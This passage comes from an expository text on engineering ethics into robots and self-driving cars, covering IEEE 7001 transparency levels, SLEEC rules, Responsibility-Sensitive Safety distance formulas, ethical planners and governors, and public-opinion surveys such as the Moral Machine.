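IEEE 7001 divides transparency into levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues summarise the levels for robots in the draft standard, and two sets of these levels appear below. IEEE later ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

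| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves | A recorder captures the scene around the robot |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive guide or simulation | A log stores sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a standard format and includes high-level decisions |
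| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators get tools for visualising the log |

The draft's threshold for compliance is very low, since a system needs to reach only level 1 for one audience. A care robot with a good manual and no recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading, and that companies should report the level for every audience. They want an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a product needs. In their example, a hospital cleaning robot needs a log of its decisions but not of the reasons for them, because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

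An inspector checks whether a feature exists, not whether it helps people understand the robot. Winfield and colleagues point out that explanations can even make people overconfident. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) develops a questionnaire on how transparent people find a robot, including how predictable it seems. But a user can find a robot predictable and still be wrong about what it will do. A designer could check for this by asking users to predict the robot's next action and counting the correct answers.

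The levels for investigators build on the "ethical black box", which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 as a robot's version of the recorders in aircraft and many road vehicles. Winfield and Winkle would have the teddy bear store only its last few hours of data, and only inside the bear, which protects the family's privacy. That is enough to investigate a fall, but not harm that builds up over weeks, such as a child's growing dependence on the bear or a patient's missed doses of medicine.

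### A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine

Menon and colleagues included a medicine reminder among Ari's functions, but their published analysis does not cover it. Suppose a company wants to build a robot with this function for an 80-year-old woman who has mild memory loss and lives alone. She wants to stay well, but does not want a machine to nag her or mention her tablets in front of visitors. Her daughter wants to know about every missed dose, while the visiting nurse wants to hear only about dangerous ones.

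These wishes conflict when the patient skips a tablet and wants to keep that private. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in a network of body sensors. One rule required the system to alert a caregiver when the patient's risk was high, and another blocked the alert if the patient asked for privacy and had not agreed to the alert.

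Whether health or privacy should come first depends on the tablet, so a fixed ranking would not work well. Missing a vitamin does little harm, but missing a blood thinner could cause a stroke. A better solution is for the patient and her doctor to sort her medicines in advance. Missed vitamins stay private, while the nurse hears about a missed or refused blood thinner if the patient has agreed to that. Engineers can write this as a SLEEC rule, which has a default duty and ordered exceptions. If the patient refuses all alerts, the doctor has to decide whether a reminder alone is safe enough for that medicine.

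Part of the value register might look like this:

| Value | Requirement | Design feature | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | The nurse learns of a missed critical dose within 30 minutes | Timed alert with a backup phone link | Skip doses, then cut the Wi-Fi | She says she took a tablet that she dropped |
| Autonomy | She can refuse a dose without nagging | "Not today" button that ends the reminders | Refuse doses and count later prompts | Confusion looks like refusal |
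| Privacy | Visitors learn nothing about her medicines | Neutral chime when anyone else is present | Stage visits, some with a silent guest | The robot fails to notice a guest |
| Honesty | She knows who will hear about a missed dose | Robot explains the arrangement whenever she asks | Ask her a week later who will hear | Her memory declines after the test |

Winfield and colleagues illustrate a higher level of transparency with a question that matches the last row. A user asks the robot what it would do if they forgot their medicine, and a truthful answer has to include "I would tell your nurse".

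The 30-minute limit has to come from a doctor, since no design process can supply it. The designers also need to know how often the robot is wrong. At three doses a day, the patient takes almost 1,100 a year. If all her medicines are critical and the robot wrongly reports 2% of doses as missed, it sends about 22 false alerts a year. In a care home with 40 such patients, staff would get more than two a day and might start to ignore the alerts. As with the robotaxi's staged crossings, a short run of successes proves little, because a robot that fails one time in ten would still get 30 results right in a row about 4% of the time.

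The reminder also creates a new hazard. If the robot does not detect that the patient has taken a tablet, it may remind her again, and she may take a second. A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time would remove most of this risk. Over-reliance is harder to remove. After a year with the robot, she may have lost the habit of checking the time herself, so the company should plan for the day the robot breaks down, perhaps with a printed schedule and a call to the nurse.

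### What the case studies found

Most published cases show that teams using these methods consider more concerns than they otherwise would. Spiekermann and Winkler report that innovation management students identified 54 ways the telemedicine service could harm a value and 63 values it could promote. They also found that the managers of a telemedicine company were reluctant to change its purpose once they had set it. After a similar exercise on UNICEF's Yoma platform, its chief technology officer estimated that the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again.

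The same article claims that the method detects ten times as many harms as ordinary development, and cites a working paper by Bednar and Spiekermann. In a later and more careful comparison, *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) had 71 students plan a smart teddy bear, a bike courier app or a telemedicine system. The students first drew up a conventional product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. After six hours of teaching on ethics, they answered the three philosophical questions. They then produced more than three times as many ideas related to values, and foresaw more harms to a wider range of people.

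Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea only the first time a student mentioned it, which favoured the roadmap exercise because it always came first. But the ethical exercise followed extra teaching and took the students through the product three more times, so some of the increase may come from the additional time and prompting. The study is good evidence that asking about values brings up more of them, but weaker evidence that these particular questions are the best ones.

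Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, tested whether the word "values" alone changes the requirements people write. In an online experiment, 293 people listed what a navigation app should always take into account. The instructions asked each group for goals, needs, user requirements, or values under one of two definitions. Another 162 people then rated the resulting requirements for their effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the app's own long-term use. Winkler found no measurable effect of the wording on the requirements' ethical potential. The participants spent about five minutes on the task and did not discuss it, so the experiment tested vocabulary and not IEEE 7000 as a whole. It suggests that a company will gain little by relabelling its goals as values.

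Recent studies look more closely at conflicts. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concerns a system that tracks factory workers. It assumes that workers want to be able to withdraw consent to monitoring at any time, which conflicts with a requirement to warn anyone who enters a dangerous area. The researchers wrote the values themselves for imagined workers and left the method for ranking them to future work. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes using simulations to find situations where road users' interests conflict, and refining the design with feedback from the people affected. This could help with the robotaxi stuck behind a cyclist, since people may find it easier to judge a particular overtake than to define fairness.

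In the body sensor study, Silva Junior and colleagues used software to search the requirements for contradictions. They found that if a patient switched from full to partial monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors, one rule required the system to stop and another required it to continue, so the controller got stuck. The designers therefore need a requirement that covers changes in consent during a task. An engineer who treats consent as a form signed at the start could easily miss this.

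All these results concern ideas, requirements and documents. To find out whether the methods prevent harm, researchers would have to develop the same product with and without them and compare what happens to users. Winkler wrote in 2023 that nobody had developed the same software in parallel like this, because of the cost and the difficulty of keeping other factors equal.

### Whether the process only certifies paperwork

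Critics can fairly say that a company could follow every step and still build a harmful robot. Under IEEE 7000, the company's leaders help rank the values, and Winkler notes that the company does not have to hire an ethicist. A "value lead" guides the work but is not in charge of ethics. Winkler, who was in the standard's working group, considers this role "too powerful and therefore dangerous" because the same person helps identify values, negotiate compromises and write the record.

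Rankings also depend on who makes them. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) separately ranked ethical requirements for six classes of robot, and their answers differed according to their perspectives and experience. They disagreed even though they had written the list of requirements together, so a manufacturer, a nurse and a patient would probably disagree more.

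Spiekermann and Winkler reply that a fixed list of values would miss what matters in a particular setting, and that the ranking criteria bring in laws and human rights from outside the company. They also argue that the value register lets an organisation trace why it made or rejected a decision. This is a real advantage, because tracing responsibility requires such evidence. If a patient dies after a missed dose, for example, a register could show who decided that the robot should not alert anyone, and what they knew.

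Their claim that the process does not treat values as trade-offs is harder to accept. The daughter cannot learn of every missed dose if her mother keeps some private, however the company ranks their values. The process can reveal this conflict before anyone builds the robot, but it gives the company no special authority to settle it.

The register is also of little use to the patient's family if only the company can read it. IEEE 7001 partly addresses this: at level 2 for lawyers and expert witnesses, a company must have carried out an ethical risk assessment that it can show them. Regulators could require this for care robots. They could also take some decisions away from manufacturers, using a distinction similar to the one Silva Junior and colleagues draw between non-negotiable constraints and values that depend on context. For example, a regulator might require that every patient be able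 to find out who will hear about a missed dose, but let the company and the patient decide how often the robot repeats a reminder.

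## Formal models and software tests of ethical constraints

A requirement in a value register protects people only once engineers build it into the machine's control software. They can write it as a rule with exceptions, a distance that a vehicle must keep, or a penalty that the software applies when comparing possible paths. Often a separate program applies the constraint by monitoring the system while it operates and changing actions that would break a rule, a method known as runtime enforcement.

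Researchers can run software with an ethical constraint through thousands of test cases, or prove mathematically that it satisfies the constraint. Both methods give better evidence of compliance than good documentation does, but neither shows whether the constraint itself is ethically sound.

### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules, like the one for the medicine robot's alerts, are named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural duties they state. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced the format in 2022. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues write each rule as "IF condition THEN duty", and each exception as "UNLESS condition IN WHICH CASE duty". A duty can have a delay, or a deadline with a fallback, such as waking a patient within five minutes or, failing that, alerting a nurse. A rule can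 also be limited to a scope, such as mealtimes.

Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. One of its nine rules applies during training sessions:

- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after one minute,
- UNLESS the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient,
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged the patient, IN WHICH CASE ask for the patient's wishes on the screen,
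- UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems, IN WHICH CASE announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

The software goes down the list until it reaches a condition that is false, and then carries out the duty on the line before it. If every condition is true, it carries out the last duty. For a patient who has stopped exercising, this gives the following results:

| Situation | What the robot does |
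|---|---|
| Finished the set | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Stopped early | Encourages the patient |
| Stopped early, already encouraged | Asks whether to rest, stop or continue |
| Stopped early, already encouraged, in pain | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |
| Stopped early, not yet encouraged, in pain | Encourages the patient |
| Finished the set, in pain | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

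The last two results are uncomfortable. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot can distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts the session. They add that the robot's ordinary control software should deal with severe problems. But the robot will still urge a patient with a moderately painful knee to carry on. A separate rule for pain that applied regardless of how many repetitions the patient had done would be safer.

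To test the enforcement software, the researchers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. They then fed the conditions to the software as if the robot's sensors had detected them, and it chose the expected duty every time. The robot received its instruction after 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Nobody in an exercise session would notice that delay, but a car on a motorway would travel more than two metres in that time.

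The rule engine, which works out the duty, accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the delay. The researchers also ran 5,500 cases on artificial rule sets of 20 to 1,200 clauses and found that the engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It took only 3 to 15 milliseconds on rule sets as large as the published ones they compared.

A match in this test shows that the software followed the rules, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. If the rules had told the robot to encourage a patient in pain, doing so would have counted as a success. The test also bypassed the robot's perception. To alert the nurse, the robot has to perceive that the patient has stopped, has done too few repetitions and is in pain. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will miss about one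 alert in seven even though the rule engine scores 100%.

Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules in interviews, which did not include nurses or patients. Their comments led to several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. Some judgements that patients might dispute are visible only in the code. For example, one rule has the robot close the door for patients who want privacy unless the room is too warm, which the code defines as 26 °C or above. The team also showed the exercise rule working on a real humanoid robot, though that prototype did not yet handle delays and deadlines.

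### When rules conflict

Two sensible rules can contradict each other. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-care robot. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. If it finds a person on the floor, it must call them within four minutes, but if the person does not agree, it must not call for several minutes. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the rules both require and forbid the call.

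A model checker, which is software that searches through possible sequences of events, can find this conflict before anyone builds the robot. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which leaves the robot time to meet the fire deadline. This removes the contradiction, but a person's refusal then applies for only a minute. An exception for fire would keep the refusal in force when there is no fire.

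Their tools can also detect when a set of rules allows a known harm or stops the robot from doing its job. Somebody first has to list the harms and describe the job, so the tools cannot detect a harm that nobody has thought of.

The word "unless" can be hard to translate into logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that must open the curtains when its user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Some earlier translations treat "unless" as "or", which becomes inconsistent with two exceptions because the result depends on how the parts are grouped. Distress could override the duty to open the curtains, or only the exception for undressed users. The choice makes no difference here, because a distressed user who is dressed gets open curtains either way. In the exercise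 rule, however, it determines whether a patient who finishes the set in pain gets a nurse or another exercise.

### A safe following distance

Some constraints on cars are easier to state as distances. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid any crash you can without causing another.

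The rule against hitting anyone from behind leads to a formula for following distance. Suppose the car in front is travelling at speed *u* and suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can, at a rate *c*. It stops after *u*²/2*c*. The following car is travelling at speed *v* and takes a time *t* to respond. In the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, at a rate *a*, so it covers *vt* + ½*at*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b* and needs another (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* to stop. The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

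*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the following car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the car in front brakes at no more than 8. The following car covers 10.4 metres during the response time and reaches 21.5 metres per second, then needs up to 57.8 metres to stop. The car in front can stop in as little as 25 metres, so the gap must be at least about 43.2 metres. If the following car's minimum braking is 6 instead of 4, the required gap shrinks to about 23.9 metres.

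The response time matters too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving software that runs on computers outside the car. If sending data to and from those computers added 0.2 seconds to the response time, the 43.2 metres would increase to 50.8.

### Who chooses the numbers

The formula is simple physics, but physics does not determine its inputs. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane moving at 20 metres per second can carry about 1,500 of them an hour at the longer following distance and 2,500 at the shorter one. The shorter distance reduces congestion, but it is safe only if the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it would hit the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h. Harder braking is also rougher on passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react.

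The assumption about the car in front is a similar choice. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a follower that has left 43.2 metres hits it at about 23 km/h. Assuming that the car in front might stop instantly would cover every case, but the gap would then be 68 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly observes that the model as a whole permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

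In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The distances ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car could brake. The longest applies when the following car is on ice and the car ahead still has grip. A 700-metre gap would be unacceptable on a dry summer day, even though a 20-metre gap would be dangerous on ice.

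They therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry and level roads or bridges close to freezing, each with its own safe distance. A proof can then cover each part, but the car may still fail to recognise which part it is in. They apply the same idea to a street of parked cars. The car can drive a little more slowly when children are nearby and very slowly when a ball rolls into the road, since traffic would never move if the software assumed that a child was waiting behind every parked car.

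The researchers also found a gap in the original formula. It compares where the two cars come to rest, which works when the car in front has the better brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the following car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping place can be safely behind the other car even though the two would have collided before stopping. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the flaw and a correction, since Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed one of them.

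Engineers can enforce the safe distance at runtime. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which complex driving software controls the car as long as the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too short, a monitor switches control to a much simpler program that brakes, then switches it back once the gap exceeds the safe distance by a margin. The complex software can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety proof depends only on the monitor and the simple program.

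Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, provided that the model's assumptions hold, but the car can still be in a crash that another driver causes. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. The guarantee suits a manufacturer that is worried about liability, but a company should also count the crashes that its cars did not cause, because more caution than the model requires might prevent some of them.

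### Sharing risk among road users

Keeping a safe distance does not determine how a car should divide a risk that it cannot remove, as in Patrick Lin's example of the car between the school bus and the cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that makes this choice explicitly. The software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, estimates the risk that each path creates for each person, and picks the path that minimizes a cost function.

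Risk in this model is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and where the vehicles hit. Age and gender are deliberately excluded. Mass matters a great deal because, when a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of the total change in speed.

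In an invented case with unrealistically high risks, a car can take one of two paths. Path A passes close to a cyclist. Path B leaves the cyclist more room but puts the car's passenger in some danger.

| | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Path B | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

The car takes path A if it minimises total risk and path B if it protects whoever is worst off. It also takes path B if it tries to keep the risks equal, since they differ by 0.020 on path A and only 0.007 on path B. Both answers are calculated correctly, so the company has to decide which goal its cars should follow.

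Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in a weighted sum. One term is the average risk and another is the inequality between people. A third, meant to protect the worst-off, depends on the greatest possible harm, whatever its probability, so it can give a different result from the table. Suppose that a collision would do the cyclist a harm of 0.4 on either path but is more likely on path A. If the passenger's possible harm is smaller, the greatest harm is 0.4 on both paths, so this term is the same for both.

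A fourth term gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues never reduce that weight to zero. They admit that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing a threat, which is a good reason to use this term sparingly or not at all.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If the limit in the invented case were 0.018 per person, the planner would reject path A however low its total was, unless every other path was unacceptable too. If no path is acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk.

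The researchers ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the principle of responsibility and weighted the others equally. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did. It exposed others to significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, though they still faced more risk than the car did.

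In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. Harm in crashes is a better test than estimated risk, because a planner that minimises a measure of risk will do well on that measure even if it does not reduce injuries.

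Legal scholars and philosophers complain that such planners hide the moral choices. Suryana and colleagues cite Kirchmair and Paulo's objection that it is unclear how designers pick the principles and settle conflicts between them. Suryana and colleagues' method, which scores each path by how well it fits the reasons of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, at least makes the weights visible. An inspector could also infer the weights that would explain a car's choices without seeing the company's source code.

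However, the method's safeguard against ignoring anyone is weak. The factor that penalises unequal weights multiplies every path's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which path ranks highest. If the cyclist's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the method cannot rank them, but at a weight of 1% the cyclist's reasons would have almost no effect on the car's choice of path. A minimum weight for each person would work better.

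*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to the car and minimising the risk to any other road user. Engineers could use it to show a regulator how the car would behave if it minimised the risk to a cyclist instead of to itself.

### Ethical governors

Runtime enforcement of ethical rules began with weapons. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate program, the governor, that intercepts a weapon's decision to use lethal force. It gathers evidence about the situation and checks the decision against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the decision fails, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software so it can find another plan, and warns the operator. If it passes,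 the governor looks for the combination of weapon, aim and release position that is likely to hit the target with the least collateral damage.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) points out that this design assumes the weapon can identify its targets accurately. The demonstrations supplied the necessary information in advance. If the governor misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier, it can apply the laws of war correctly and still permit an attack on the bus.

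Later governors did more than block actions. Arkin's group built one to help people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers misread them. It detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with words or gestures. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a "consequence engine", which simulates how each possible action would affect the robot and nearby people. The robot can then leave its own route to intercept someone heading for danger.

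Researchers then began to prove properties of these programs. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), a robot and a human were at risk of falling into a hole in the floor. One property was that the robot would choose an action that made it fall in only if every other action would have ended with the robot or the human in the hole, or the human in a collision. Another system, ETHAN, chose between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Dennis and Fisher report that a model checker verified that ETHAN broke an ethical principle only when all the other available plans were worse according to a ranking that people had written.

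The most recent governor in this line gives up much of that certainty. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor*, trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model reads a description of the robot arm's next task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

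*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*V*

Here *m* is the larger of the two probabilities, safe or unsafe, and *V* is their variance. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The middle term sensibly raises the score when the model's prediction is uncertain. The last term raises it when the prediction is certain, because the variance of the two probabilities is greatest then and zero when they are equal. This term therefore gives a slightly higher score to a task confidently classified as safe than to one whose classification is uncertain.

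The model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly. It caught 866 unsafe cases, missed 419 (about one in three), and wrongly flagged 324 safe ones. During training, its error fell almost to zero on the training examples but roughly tripled on others, a sign that it was memorising. The governor let unsafe tasks through more often than it stopped safe ones, which doesn't fit the paper's description of it as a conservative safety filter, since such a filter would mostly err by stopping safe tasks.

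The researchers tested the governor only on written descriptions of simulated tasks. It does not sense the physical scene, so it would give "put the box on the table" the same score whether or not a child's hand was on the table. The researchers intend it to work alongside ordinary physical safety controls, which it should never replace. Its potential advantage is breadth, since nobody could write a rule for every unwise thing a person might ask a robot arm to do.

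All these kinds of governor usually evaluate one action or a short plan at a time. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes adding up small departures from acceptable behaviour over a longer period. For example, each of a care robot's reminders may be justified, but forty a day may still wear a patient down. The medicine robot's "not today" button deals with one such case, but a running total could reveal others that the designers had not expected.

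### What proofs and simulations leave open

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, which no test can. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving machines, and proves that a car that follows them will not hit the car in front. The paper also converts the model into code that can run in a simulator, in a way that preserves the proof. If a simulated car crashes while using a version that has not been proved safe, the crash exposes a mistake in that version.

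The proof holds only if the car in front does not brake harder than expected or roll backwards, the road provides enough grip, and the sensors measure speed and distance correctly. Koopman and colleagues note that sensor readings always contain some error, and that a run of bad readings can invalidate any guarantee.

Mobileye proposes using at least two independent sensing systems. If each failed in one of every 30,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could check each system's failure rate with a realistic amount of recorded driving. Independence is much harder to establish, because fog or a low sun can affect two systems at once.

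Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a strong argument for accepting these difficulties, which is that test driving alone is not a practical way to show that self-driving cars are safe enough. They put the rate of fatal crashes for human drivers at about one per million hours and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the driving software. As with the staged pedestrian crossings, even a clean record would not prove the cars safe.

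A computer can simulate billions of miles of driving cheaply, but the simulator has to predict how people will respond to the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can be accurate for one version of the driving software and wrong for the next, because the new version may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled. In the simulation of the ethical planner, other road users did not react to the car at all, so the 2,000 scenarios would not have shown whether giving cyclists more room made oncoming drivers swerve.

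Simulation is more useful for comparing designs and finding failures than for showing that failures are rare. To show that, a company needs records of vehicles on real roads and of the exercise robot with real patients, some of whom will hide their pain.

Proofs and simulations cannot determine how much risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist, or how long a robot should respect a person's refusal of help. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open and want society to agree on them, starting with studies of road users' preferences.

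## Surveys and interviews on how vehicles should distribute harm

Society needs to know what people think before it can agree on how cars should distribute risk. Researchers have studied this since at least 2015, usually by describing an unavoidable crash and asking people whom the car should hit. The answers vary with the wording of the question, and German law forbids designers to act on one of the most popular answers.

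### Cars that people praise but would not buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of between 182 and 451 people each. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

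In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a relative. They still leaned towards the sacrifice as the moral choice, but they did not want to buy a car that would make it. The same participants rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale of 1 to 100, and the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised deaths.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each person would rather ride in one that puts its passengers first. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, as some do with vaccination, but the participants disliked that too. Even when the car could save ten people, their average agreement with a law requiring it to minimise deaths was only about 40 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood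 of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

A rule that saves lives in rare crashes could therefore lead to more deaths overall by putting buyers off. Suppose self-driving cars would save 1,000 lives a year, and a self-sacrifice rule would save two more. If the rule delayed the cars by just one day, almost three people would die whom the cars would have saved, more than the rule saves in a year. This argument assumes that people will act as they said they would, and Bonnefon and colleagues note that opinion on such a new subject may change. It also applies better to private cars than to robotaxis, because robotaxi passengers choose a ride, not the software.

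### Forty million decisions

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. It collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of a car that was about to kill somebody whether it swerved or stayed on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 such scenarios.

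The pictures varied nine factors: people or pets, swerving or staying on course, passengers or pedestrians, the number of lives, sex, age, fitness, social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because several factors changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates each factor's effect averaged over all the others. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, roughly as if visitors chose the young three times out of four.

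None of the six personal characteristics that the researchers examined, including the visitor's own age, reversed any of these preferences. Preferences differed more between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers found three clusters with substantially different preferences. Their Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and their Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A company that followed local opinion might therefore have to sell cars with different crash rules in different countries.

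The visitors had chosen to play an online game about fatal crashes. A huge sample makes random error tiny, but it does not make the participants typical of their countries.

### When equal treatment is one of the answers

The Moral Machine did not let visitors answer that a car should ignore traits such as age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option chose equal treatment.

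In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second survey, where the third option was to decide who lives and who dies without considering personal features. Equality remained the most popular answer on gender, fitness and status, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

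Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should count. The middle position meant that the factor should not count. Most visitors still favoured the young and pedestrians who crossed legally. The most common answer on sex, fitness and social status was equality, although the same visitors had tended to spare high-status characters in the pictures. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result, but the pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider.

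Equal treatment also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that ignores sex may still have to hit either a man or a woman. It could choose at random, alternate from one crash to the next, or stay on course. They offered these rules to 102 people, who picked the impartial option 68% of the time. Staying on course was the most popular, at 76%. It is also the easiest to program, but if a mother and child are both in the car's path and it could swerve to save either one, staying on course kills both.

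The results on age show how much depends on the question:

| How researchers asked about young and old | Result |
|---|---|
| Pictures with two outcomes | Young characters spared far more often |
| Third option: treat both equally | 77% chose it |
| Third option: ignore personal features when deciding who dies | 61% chose it |
| Slider with a neutral middle | Most common answer favoured the young |
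| Third option: a specific impartial rule | 41% chose it; 59% saved the young |

The studies differ in their samples as well as their questions, so wording may not explain the whole range of results. But a designer could find majority support in them both for counting age and for ignoring it.

### What German law requires

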